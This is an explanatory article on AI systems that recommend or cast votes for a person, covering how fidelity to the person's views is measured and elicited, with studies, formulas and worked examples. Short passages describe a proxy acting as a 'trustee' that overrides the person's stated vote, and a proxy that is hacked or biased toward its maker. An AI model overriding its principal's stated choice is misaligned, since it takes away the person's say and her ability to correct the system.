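# How AI representatives turn a person's political views into a recommended vote, and where fidelity is lost

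## What an AI representative is and how it reaches a recommendation

An AI representative is an AI system that recommends or casts a vote on behalf of one person, the *principal*. The vote may concern a ballot measure, a candidate or party, or a proposal at a company's annual meeting. The system may be a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, or a program built for the purpose. Some authors call it an AI delegate, a digital twin or a political proxy. Its simpler predecessors are websites that ask a visitor a few policy questions and then name the closest party. Unlike those sites, the large language models behind today's chatbots can take in a person's views in her own words and read a proposal that nobody prepared them for.

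The aim is *fidelity*, which means that the recommendations match the judgements the principal would reach on the same proposals.

Suppose a voter tells a chatbot that she is a liberal Democrat who wants her city to build more housing but is tired of new taxes. She pastes in a ballot measure that would have the city borrow $200 million for subsidised flats and repay the loan through a property tax, and she asks how to vote. A few seconds later, the chatbot gives her an answer and a paragraph of reasons. There are six stages between her question and that answer.

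1. Elicitation means finding out what the principal thinks. The system asks questions or simply takes what the voter volunteers, and it ends up with a set of statements, here a single sentence. She never mentioned that she voted against a similar bond four years ago, because nobody asked.
2. The profile is the stored record of her views that the model consults when it judges a proposal. It may be her sentence word for word, a summary of it, or a long file of answers and past votes. A summary that reads "progressive, pro-housing" has already dropped the taxes.
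3. The prior is what the system expects her to think about a proposal before it has read that proposal. The model combines her profile with whatever its training text associates with people like her, and the result is something like "probably yes on housing bonds". If she is an unusual liberal Democrat, that expectation fits her neighbours better than it fits her.
4. Reading the proposal turns legal text into an account of what a yes vote would do: who pays, for how long, and what happens if the measure fails. If the model misses an exemption, or repeats a campaign's description of the measure, it goes on to answer a question that isn't on the ballot.
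5. Applying the profile sets her wish for housing against her dislike of taxes and yields a yes, a no or a probability. She never said which matters more to her, so the model has to supply the weights. They may come from the *model default*, the position the model takes on an issue when it knows nothing about the principal.
6. Justification starts from the verdict and produces reasons that she can read. A faithful justification names what in fact produced the recommendation. "You support more housing" may be true of her and still not be why the answer came out as yes, and then she can correct the stated reason without changing anything.

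A chatbot doesn't run these as separate steps. It may write the whole reply at once, without showing which parts come from the profile and which from the prior. Distinguishing the steps is still useful because their failures need different repairs. For example, asking the voter ten more questions about her outlook will not fix a misread clause. A recommendation can also match her vote by luck, when two errors cancel out.

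Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, compress the process into one function:

$$\pi_i: (x_i, p_k) \Rightarrow P(y_{ik}=1 \mid x_i, p_k)$$

Here $x_i$ is the system's record of person $i$'s preferences, $p_k$ is the proposal, and $y_{ik}=1$ means a vote in favour. The formula gives the probability of a vote in favour based only on that record and the proposal.

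### Inferring values from statements and choices

That gap is the subject of *value learning*, the problem of inferring what a person cares about from their statements and choices. The system has to infer these values because it can't observe them directly.

Suppose the voter once supported a small tax for libraries and opposed a larger one for a stadium. She may like public services and dislike subsidies to private business, or she may accept small taxes and reject big ones. Both explanations fit both votes, but for a large public hospital bond, the first predicts a yes and the second a no. Ten more votes on small library taxes would not help to choose between the explanations, since both predict the same vote on each.

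Choices are also imperfect evidence of what a person would want on reflection. Fulay and colleagues point out that an investor who votes in a hurry may decide differently from the same investor with time to study the issue. They hope that AI representatives will eventually predict the better-informed vote. They connect this idea to what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "extrapolated volition", the choices people would make if they knew more and reasoned better. Such a prediction is much harder to check than a forecast of tomorrow's vote, because the person would first have to study the issue, perhaps for a month. The paper lists how to evaluate such preferences, without imposing one "correct" preference on people, as an open research problem.

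A more basic objection appears in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy* that mostly favours the technology. The objection is that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having them for a machine to discern. If so, voters have no preference yet on many obscure measures, and a system that reports one has partly created it. A voter may then come to believe the system's version. The objection is strongest for unfamiliar proposals, which are also the ones where people most want help.

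### Handing over the judgement

Delegation creates what economists call the *principal-agent problem*. The agent acts for the principal but knows more about the matter and may want or assume something different. A client could check a lawyer's work, but that takes the effort that hiring the lawyer was supposed to save. Similarly, a voter who asks an AI representative about a housing bond because she has no time to read it would have to read it to check the recommendation.

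A language model has no seat to keep and no donors to please, but "incorruptible", the word Fulay and colleagues use for AI representatives, is too strong. According to AI Frontiers, a proxy could serve somebody else if it were hacked or biased towards the views of the company that built it. Campaign strategists have also found a legal way to try to influence chatbots. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times report of July 2026, they have begun publishing more material online in the formats that chatbots tend to draw on, such as bullet points.

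AI representatives can have different degrees of freedom. A *delegate* votes as the principal would vote, while a *trustee*, a role political theorists associate with Edmund Burke, votes as it judges best for the principal, even against the principal's stated view. Fulay and colleagues describe their AI representatives as delegates, but they also hope to predict better-informed votes, which can require acting as a trustee. If a voter says no today and the system votes yes because it predicts she would change her mind after enough reading, she will see it as a trustee, even if its designers call it a delegate.

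AI representatives also differ in how much they leave to the voter. A system can *advise*, setting out facts and arguments and letting her draw the conclusion. It can *recommend* a vote, which she remains free to ignore. Or it can *cast* the vote, in which case she may learn of a mistake only afterwards.

The proposal in AI Frontiers covers all three. It begins with an assistant that advises on donations, candidates and ballot initiatives. It then moves to a proxy that asks clarifying questions when it is unsure of the principal's position, but doesn't consult her when her past behaviour makes that position clear. "Far more speculatively", voters could authorise the proxy to vote, and millions of proxies might one day debate and vote on legislation in an assembly. The argument for this is that people can't research hundreds of ballot items a year, and those with the least time and money vote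 least, so equal access to a good proxy could give them a more equal say. As a safeguard, the proxy would guess the principal's answers to new questions and check the guesses with her, which would show her how reliable it is and help it adjust how often it asks.

The weak point is the middle step. The system itself decides whether a position is clear, and a confident misreading never triggers a question.

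### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

A single conversation can move from advice to recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, because she wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor. Claude gave her voter guides, described each race and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. ChatGPT also resisted at first when Chris Johnson, a libertarian-minded Republican in Atlanta, asked which candidate was the most libertarian. He told it to go by voting records, and it suggested a candidate for governor. Johnson said afterwards that he was "not sure that everything was correct."

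A reporter sought out the people in these stories because they had used AI to vote, so the stories don't show how common this is. The best count is Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which analyzes data that Anthropic, Claude's developer, released on conversations in April and May 2026. Politics made up about 0.5% of US conversations and ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary. Only 3% produced advice or a recommendation, or roughly 15 in every 100,000 conversations on all topics.

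Elections raise the political share. In eight states with primaries in May, it rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5%, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Free Systems estimates the effect at about 20% and projects a share of 0.7% for the November midterms, though it calls that projection crude.

The Free Systems data record the main thing Claude produced, not what the user hoped to get, so they support a narrower claim than its conclusion that Americans want information from Claude and not recommendations. Anthropic trains Claude to help people reach their own conclusions instead of steering them, and Taylor first asked for a recommendation but did not get one. The categories also overlap. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat in the Inquirer's report, asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate, checked some of the links and filled in his ballot on the spot. Claude's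 answer would presumably count as a summary, though he used it much as he would a recommendation. The 3% figure is therefore a fair measure of how often Claude gave political advice that spring, but a poor measure of how often it shaped a vote. It also covers only one company's users, before the general election.

### Shareholder votes

Company shareholders also vote on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders, mostly by proxy, meaning they send instructions instead of voting in person. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*, a Bloomberg story of January 2026 that relied on an unnamed source, described an internal JPMorgan platform called Proxy IQ that would "assist with voting" and analyse data on more than 3,000 annual meetings. It would replace proxy advisers, the firms that tell large investors how to vote. Torrenzano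 (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, went further, writing that the bank's asset-management arm would "rely solely" on the platform.

JPMorgan's own account is more modest. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes an internal tool that supports staff in their voting decisions. AI helps them assess filings, aggregate data and summarise research for more than 3,000 US meetings. The press gave the same figure, so this is very probably the same project. Since April 1, 2026, the firm has used no proxy-adviser research in the United States, except for conflicts of interest and legally required delegations. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), staff and portfolio managers decide the votes by the firm's rules, which they may override, and outside services still administer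 the voting instructions. People therefore act as the trustees, and AI helps them with the reading. Nobody elicits individual clients' political views, so Proxy IQ is not an AI representative in the sense used here. No evaluation of its performance seems to have appeared by October 2026.

Fulay and colleagues propose AI representatives for people who invest through mutual funds, whose managers normally vote the shares with little knowledge of what the investors think. Some managers now let investors choose from a menu of ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors opted in to a pilot run by Vanguard, one of the largest managers. Each investor would build a profile by answering background and policy questions, some open-ended, and would update the answers over time. A language model would estimate the investor's vote on every proposal, either from the profile in its prompt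 or after further training on that investor's past preferences. The investor would receive the decision with its reasons and could correct the representative.

The fund would then add up the estimates, weighting each investor by $v_i$, the share of the fund's money that is hers:

$$\sum_i v_i\,\pi_i(x_i, p_k)$$

Even this last step can lose information. If three investors hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and their estimated probabilities of support are 0.55, 0.2 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 39.5%. Rounding each estimate to yes or no first, which the paper also allows, raises support to 50%, because the largest investor's 0.55 counts as a full yes and the other two estimates count as no. The paper contains no experiment, though the political scientist Andrew Hall has tested AI on shareholder votes.

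US regulators have cleared a cruder form of automated voting for people who own shares directly. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that about 30% of retail investors vote, against roughly 77% of institutions. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission have told Exxon Mobil, Goldman Sachs and Tesla that they may enrol shareholders in standing instructions to vote with the board at every meeting. Votes are then cast from a one-line profile, without any reading of the proposal. The investor activist James McRitchie called the design "blatantly one-sided" and wanted instructions built on shareholders' own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on pay. Companies don't have to offer that, but guidance of October 8, 2026 clarified that, with certain caveats, a programme could let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. An AI representative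 might qualify as the third party, though this is an inference and the staff are not reported to have said so. The programmes saw little use in the 2026 season.

AI Frontiers suggests that political proxies might appear first outside government. Its one example is a proposal for AI to vote on behalf of investment funds that control shareholder votes.

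## How agreement between person and representative is measured

The usual measure of fidelity is the *agreement rate*, the share of proposals on which the recommendation equals the principal's own, separately recorded vote. For person $i$ and $K$ proposals, with $\hat{y}_{ik}$ for the recommendation and $y_{ik}$ for her own vote, it is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{ik}=y_{ik}]$$

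where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If the voter with the housing bond and her chatbot match on eight of ten measures, the agreement rate is 80%.

The person has to record their vote before seeing the recommendation. Otherwise a persuasive AI representative can raise its score by changing their mind. Votes on ten measures give only a rough estimate of how often the representative agrees with one person, since eight matches out of ten are consistent with a long-run rate from about 44% to 97%. Researchers therefore pool results from many people, but a pooled rate of 80% can include some people whose representatives agree with them 95% of the time and others whose representatives agree only 50% of the time.

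The agreement rate also treats the representative as a delegate, expected to vote as the person would. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, point out that most research scores models by how well they reproduce the preferences people express. If a representative acts as a trustee and overrules the person, its vote counts as a disagreement even if she later decides it was right.

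### What a score has to beat

Suppose 80 of 100 people vote yes on a bond measure. A program that prints "yes" for everybody, without reading the measure or anyone's profile, scores 80% agreement. It is wrong about all 20 people who vote no, the ones for whom a personal representative would have made a difference.

Now take a system that gets 70 of the 80 yes voters right and 10 of the 20 no voters. It also scores 80%, but it has learned something about individuals. One way to separate the two is to ask what each would score by luck, given how often it says yes. The second system says yes to 80 people in 100, so if it handed out those answers at random it would match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, expresses agreement $A$ as a share of the room above the chance rate $C$:

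$$\kappa = \frac{A-C}{1-C}$$

The second system scores (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The program that always prints "yes" scores zero, because its agreement rate and its chance rate are both 80%.

The easiest baseline to beat is a coin flip, which gets 50% of yes/no votes right on average. Always guessing the more common vote is harder to beat, and on partisan measures, guessing that everyone follows their party is harder still. Suppose 45 of 50 Democrats back a measure and 40 of 50 Republicans oppose it. Guessing the more common vote gets 55% right, but guessing by party gets 85%. If a representative interviews each person for two hours and scores 86%, the interviews have added one percentage point. Guessing by party tends to miss voters who break with their party, such as a liberal Democrat who is tired of new taxes.

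### The retest ceiling

People also contradict themselves. *Retest consistency* is the share of questions that a person answers the same way when asked again later. If a voter repeats only 80% of her answers after two weeks, it seems unfair to expect an AI representative to match 95% of her first answers. Researchers therefore often divide agreement by retest consistency, so a raw agreement of 68% becomes 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

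*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) popularised this approach. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, covering their life stories, work, money and political views. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

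*Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that the study's best-known figure, 85%, is normalised and not a raw agreement rate. The actual share of correct answers was closer to two in three.

The first version of the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports raw agreement on 150 questions, after the researchers removed 27 that overlapped with the interview. The last two columns below are calculated from the first.

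| How the answer is produced | Raw agreement | Divided by retest | Share of the gap between commonest answer and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.44 | – |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

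Dividing by the person's own consistency raises every score, including the baselines. Giving every participant the same most common answer scores 0.75. The model using the interview scores 0.87, about half the distance from that baseline to the person's own consistency, which is 1.0 on this scale. That is a real achievement, but a smaller one than "87% as good as the person" suggests.

The normalised figure can also go wrong outright. For the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between the best simulations and the participants, against 0.95 for the participants' own retest. Yet the normalised value is 1.00, which would suggest perfection. The likely cause is that the paper averages each person's own ratio, so a few people with very low retest scores pull the average up. (The same method puts its interview figure at 0.88 instead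 of the table's 0.87.)

Retest consistency is also not a strict ceiling on a representative's agreement with a person. Suppose a voter answers yes to a question 90% of the time. Two of her answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A representative that always says yes matches 90% of her answers, so its normalised score is 0.90 / 0.82 = 1.10. It averages out the variation in her answers, which she can't do on any single occasion. Reporting raw agreement, the best simple baseline and retest consistency separately tells the reader more than combining them into one ratio.

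In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten scored questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten, so part of the task was looking things up. A representative has less of that help with a ballot measure that nobody has discussed with the voter. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, although they collected the data before then.

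### Accuracy and correlation in the Columbia studies

A group at Columbia University built a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, for the same purpose (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They asked 2,058 US adults 500 questions over several weeks, on demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and well-known behavioural experiments. They held back 88 of the questions to test the simulations, or "digital twins", and asked those 88 again to measure retest consistency, which was 81.7%. The twins scored about 72%, or 88% of the retest figure.

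These percentages measure how close the twin's answers are to the person's, not how often they match. For answers on a scale, the Columbia group divides the distance between the two answers by the scale's range and subtracts the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83 even though its answer is wrong. Random answers also score well on this kind of measure.

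The follow-up, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), reported less favorable results. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins, built on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The researchers compared twins given the person's full record with twins given only 14 demographic facts (including party and ideology), and with a model given no information about the person.

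| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Compared with the demographic facts, the full record produced no gain in accuracy that the researchers could distinguish from chance. It noticeably improved the correlation, but 0.197 is still weak. Squared, it accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

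Accuracy and correlation can give different results because accuracy depends on how far the twin's answer is from the person's, while correlation depends on whether the twins put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off in both cases, so accuracy is the same, but only the twins built from the full record show which person feels less in control.

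A model can rank voters correctly and still get their votes wrong. Suppose two voters' support for a bond is 40 and 60 out of 100, and people vote yes above 50. A model that predicts 55 and 75 ranks the two correctly but gets the first voter's vote wrong. A model can also be accurate without telling voters apart. If 95% of voters back a measure, a model that predicts yes for everyone has 95% accuracy and no correlation with the actual votes. Agreement matters most to a principal because she cares about her own vote. Correlation is useful because it shows whether the profile helps the model distinguish between voters.

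"Correlation" can refer to two different calculations. Peng and colleagues correlate answers across people for each question, while the figures from Park and colleagues that drew attention correlate answers across questions for each person. The second number tends to be much higher, because some statements are popular with nearly everybody and a model can learn that without any information about the individual. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also tests whether the items of a personality questionnaire relate to the underlying traits in the same way for twins as for people. If they don't, a twin's score and a person's score aren't on the same scale, and comparing them means little.

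Rich profiles helped a lot in one project and little in the other, and the match between profile and question explains this better than the quality of the model. Park and colleagues predicted social attitudes partly from other social attitudes, whereas the Columbia twins answered questions on unfamiliar topics from personality scales and reasoning tests, and their correlations were lower still on political topics. Park and colleagues also found that richer profiles did not help at all in games played for real money, which neither interviews nor attitude surveys cover. Changing the model made little difference. In Park and colleagues' data, adding interviews and survey answers to demographics raised agreement by about 12 points with both the old GPT-4o and Opus 5.5, and Peng and colleagues did no better overall when they switched to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. For an AI representative, whether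 the profile covers the subject of the ballot measure therefore probably matters more than how long it is.

### Relatives as a human benchmark

Doctors have long asked relatives to predict what a patient who can't speak would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates separately answered hypothetical treatment questions. The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer in 68% of about 19,500 paired responses. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

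Even close family members who have known a patient for decades often get the patient's answers wrong. If patients repeated their own answers 80% of the time when asked again, the relatives' normalised score would be 0.85, the same score that made the interview-based simulations famous.

The results for relatives and for a chatbot with a transcript come from different tests, so they don't show that the chatbot knows people as well as their families do. The treatment questions mostly had two answers, so chance was near 50%, whereas random guessing on the General Social Survey gets 35%. Life-sustaining treatment is also a more unusual thing to predict than an opinion on taxes. A fair comparison would have the voter's spouse and the AI representative fill in the same ballot for her. Later work has aimed to replace the relatives. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed, but did not test, training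 a language model on a patient's own writings and records to predict her treatment choices.

### Right totals, wrong votes

*Individual fidelity* means that each person's recommendation matches her vote. *Group fidelity* means that the recommendations add up to the right total. A system can have group fidelity even when many individual recommendations are wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 people vote yes, and the system recommends a no vote for 15 of them and a yes vote for 15 of the 40 who vote no. The total is still 60 to 40, but the system has misrepresented 30 people.

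Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 short profiles of American survey respondents, covering demographics, ideology and interest in politics, and had it predict each person's presidential vote. For 2016, it was right about 83.2% of 1,978 people and wrong about roughly 330. Its overall Democratic share was still off by only 0.1 percentage points, because the errors cancelled out. This was partly because its predictions were about nine points too Republican for men and about as much too Democratic for women.

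Taking a majority vote over repeated runs did not correct the model's mistakes, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents. For 2020, about 85% of individual votes were predicted correctly and the overall error was 3.1 points, but the predicted Democratic share among the 89 Native American respondents was 13.5 points too high.

High individual agreement doesn't guarantee the right total either. In a race that stands at 52 to 48, a system that is right about 95% of voters but whose errors all turn yes into no reports 47 to 53, and the measure fails. What matters for the total is the balance of the errors:

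$$\text{reported yes share} - \text{true yes share} = \frac{\text{false yes} - \text{false no}}{\text{number of voters}}$$

This distinction determines which evidence is relevant to each use. A fund manager who wants to know how its investors lean as a group can tolerate errors that cancel out across investors, but a voter who asks for a recommendation is not helped when someone else's recommendation is wrong in the opposite direction.

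### How losses accumulate

An agreement rate describes the end of the process, after every stage has had its chance to go wrong. A simple model shows how small errors add up. Suppose stage $i$ flips the yes/no answer with probability $e_i$, independently of the other stages. The final answer is right if the number of flips is even, since two flips cancel. Score each stage +1 if it leaves the answer alone and −1 if it flips it. The average score of stage $i$ is $1-2e_i$, and because the stages are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. Converting that back to a probability gives

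$$A = \frac{1+\prod_i(1-2e_i)}{2}$$

Three stages with a 10% error rate each give an agreement of (1 + 0.8³) / 2 = 75.6%. This consists of the 72.9% of cases in which no stage errs and the 2.7% in which two errors cancel. If all five stages before the justification have a 10% error rate, agreement falls to 66.4%. A process in which every stage is 90% reliable can therefore agree with the person less often than the party line does.

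The model rests on assumptions that real systems break:

- Every stage passes on a yes or a no. In practice the early stages pass on text, and an omission from a profile may affect one proposal in fifty or all of them.
- Yes and no are equally likely to flip. A model default that favours public spending would flip more no votes than yes votes on bonds.
- The stages err independently. The same leaning could distort both the summary of the voter's views and the weighing of the measure, and then the second error would add to the first instead of cancelling it.
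- Every proposal is equally difficult. Suppose instead that half the proposals are easy, with no errors, and each of the three stages fails on 20% of the hard ones. The average error per stage is still 10%, but overall agreement rises to 80.4%, while on the hard half it is only 60.8%.

The last case is probably the most realistic, and a single average hides it. A representative can score well on familiar party issues but do little better than chance on the obscure measures the voter wanted help with.

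### Finding the stage at fault

To find which stage loses fidelity, a researcher can replace one stage's output with a version the person has approved, keep everything else the same, and measure agreement again. For example, the researcher shows the housing voter the summary that reduced her views to "progressive, pro-housing". She adds that she is tired of new taxes, and the model judges the same proposals using the corrected summary. Her votes have to be recorded before she sees the summary, in case correcting it changes her mind.

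The improvement understates the stage's own error, because the remaining stages go on spoiling some of the answers that it now gets right. Under the same assumptions, if agreement rises from $A$ to $A'$, the error of the repaired stage was

$$e_i = \frac{A'-A}{2A'-1}$$

If three stages each have a 10% error rate, repairing one raises agreement from 75.6% to 82%. Dividing this 6.4-point gain, 0.064, by 0.64 gives the repaired stage's original error rate of 10%.

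No published study seems to have done this with versions that the principals approved. Park and colleagues came closest when they replaced the interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries written by a language model. Agreement fell only slightly on average, from 69.4% to 68.7%. Peng and colleagues likewise found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record did about as well. But Park's participants never saw the summaries, so nobody knows what they would have corrected.

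Another approach keeps the profile but changes the model that makes predictions from it. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal records, plus up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29. With those extra answers, it should have done far better if the records contained the information needed, so much of the twins' loss there probably came from what the questionnaire asked, or from people being hard to predict at all. Park and colleagues trained a language model on other participants' answers, which raised agreement from Opus 5.5's 72.8% to 75.2%, still more than four points below the participants' own retest.

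## Finding out what the person thinks

If the housing voter never says she is tired of new taxes, no later stage can recover that view. Whether she says so depends largely on how she is asked.

### Six ways to ask

The quickest way to find out what a voter thinks is to ask her for a written statement. She decides what matters and puts it in her own words, so the statement covers what comes to mind first but leaves out what she forgets. People also often misdescribe their own rules. In an experiment reported in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), one participant wrote that a valid email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A voter who writes "I oppose new taxes" may likewise support a new tax for the fire service.

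A fixed questionnaire gets a person's answers on subjects she would never have raised herself. The Swiss voting-advice site Smartvote writes a new one for each election. According to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), the full version has 60 questions on specific policies (such as raising the retirement age), seven on values and eight on public spending. A short version has 30. Because everyone gets the same questions, the site can compare a voter directly with the candidates. The policy questions have four possible answers and no midpoint, so an undecided voter has to lean one way or give no answer. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out that the designers also decide which disagreements count. If one question asks about housing and another about taxes, a voter can say yes to more housing and no to higher taxes, and her answers still won't show how she would vote on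 a bond that raises taxes to pay for housing.

With worked examples, the system presents such conflicts directly by showing her a few past measures and asking how she would vote on each. Her votes reflect her priorities even if she can't explain them, but several explanations may fit the same votes, as with the library and stadium taxes. Examples are most useful when they closely resemble the coming decision. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that adding a person's response to one advertisement or mailing helped a model predict how they would rate another of the same type.

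In an adaptive interview, the model chooses each question based on the earlier answers. If a voter wants housing but not taxes, it can ask which she would give up. But the model also chooses what to leave out, and it may keep returning to the subject she happened to mention first.

In a debate, the model argues against a person's answers. This shows which positions she keeps under pressure and which exceptions she grants. But she may give up a position only because she argues badly, or the debate may change her mind. In both cases, the system records the outcome of the debate, which may not match what she thought before it.

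A system can infer a person's political views without asking her anything by reading the newsletters she follows and treating their outlook as hers. This covers many issues with little effort, but the opinions belong to the writers, and people also read things they disagree with. Her own writing would be better evidence. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) cites research in which models did better with people's digital traces or years of their public comments than with ordinary persona descriptions.

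### The Stanford class test

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a class at Stanford's business school in which thirty undergraduates built their own AI representatives. The week before the session, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals. They knew the instructors were collecting their preferences, but not that the votes would later serve as a test.

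In class, each student talked to Claude about how they vote. A program saved their answers in a file called preferences.json and later placed it, word for word, in the instructions of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Nobody retrained the model, so all that the agent had to go on was the file. The instructors expected simple yes/no answers to practice proposals, but many students went about it differently. Hall and colleagues describe five methods:

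- One student opened with a paragraph about labour, gender and inequality, then answered about twenty questions. She noticed that most of them covered ground her paragraph had already covered. She therefore asked for ten rapid-fire questions that Claude expected her to find hard, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. Her agent matched all ten of her votes.
- Another student answered only a handful of questions before telling Claude to interview him about his values and push back on what he said. From time to time, Claude summarised what it had concluded, and he responded to the summaries. His agent also matched all ten votes.
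- A third student answered just five questions, but at length. Each answer gave his decision, a rule for similar cases, the evidence to consult and the exceptions. His rule on emissions also applied to pollution and deforestation, but he told the agent to treat ESG (investing by environmental, social and governance criteria) separately.
- A fourth student let Claude choose the questions. After ten, he asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on everything else. Some of the assumptions were narrow because the questions had clustered around a few subjects. But Claude also guessed a principle that he had never stated and now recognised as his own: he wanted companies to be transparent, without new constraints on what they do.
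- A fifth student skipped the questions. She had Claude read the Substack newsletters she follows and write a "constitution" of her values from them.

On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes. Hall and colleagues give individual scores only for the two agents with perfect scores, so readers can't tell whether the reading list did worse than the long answers.

They put the odds of two perfect scores by luck at about 1 in 4,600 and suggest that hard questions and debate are "probably a good path forward". The calculation behind such odds is short. If an agent matches each vote with probability $a$, it gets all ten right with probability $q = a^{10}$. With $n$ agents, the probability of two or more perfect scores is

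$$P = 1-(1-q)^n - nq(1-q)^{n-1}$$

For a coin-flipping agent, $a$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 1 in 1,024. The published odds are then consistent with a test of about 22 agents. Hall and colleagues don't report how many agents they scored. If they scored agents for all thirty students, the odds would be about 1 in 2,500.

The average agent did better than a coin flip, so a coin flip is also the wrong comparison. The table shows what happens if every agent matches 62% of votes in the long run.

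| Agents scored | Two or more perfect scores if all match 50% | Two or more perfect scores if all match 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 in 4,600 | 1.5% |
| 30 | 1 in 2,500 | 2.6% |

A probability of 1.5% is still low, so the agents probably weren't all equally good, but that doesn't show that the method made the difference. Some students may be easier to predict, for example because they back every environmental proposal. Suppose half of 22 agents match 50% of votes and the other half 74%, only because their students differ. The average is still 62%, but the chance of two or more perfect scores rises to about 10%.

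Hall and colleagues also identified the winning methods after seeing the scores. The two students had both asked for a challenge, but one had answered about thirty questions and the other only a few. If both had answered many questions, that might have seemed to explain their success instead. The methods are therefore a hypothesis, and Hall and colleagues themselves say the methods need repeated tests.

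A fair test would assign students to methods at random. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 62% to 72%, it would need roughly 340 votes per method, or about 35 students with ten votes each. It would need more if some students are much easier to predict than others.

The average of 62% is also hard to judge. Hall and colleagues don't report how the class split on each proposal, and if the more common vote averaged 62% support, always guessing it would have done just as well. They didn't measure retest consistency either, so unstable answers may account for some of the mismatches.

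### Can a model choose better questions?

Two of the five students found that Claude kept asking about the same few subjects. Research on better ways to question people goes back to 2023, when Li and colleagues proposed that language models should find out what people want by asking them questions.

In a study with 388 participants, GPT-4 interviewed some people for up to five minutes, using yes/no questions, open questions or invented cases to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. The topics were which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what makes an email address valid. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgement of new cases. The interviews beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and participants found them no more demanding. For recommending articles, open questions also did significantly better than having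 people rate examples from a collection. On stealing bread, the topic closest to politics, the study was too small to establish that interviews beat paragraphs.

GPT-4 chose its questions by intuition, so to speak. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, calculate how much each question is likely to reveal. Let $Z$ be the vote the system wants to predict, $h$ the answers so far, $x$ a possible next question and $Y$ the answer to it. The expected information gain is

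$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(Z \mid h) - \mathbb{E}_Y\left[H(Z \mid h, x, Y)\right]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely and 0 when the vote is certain.

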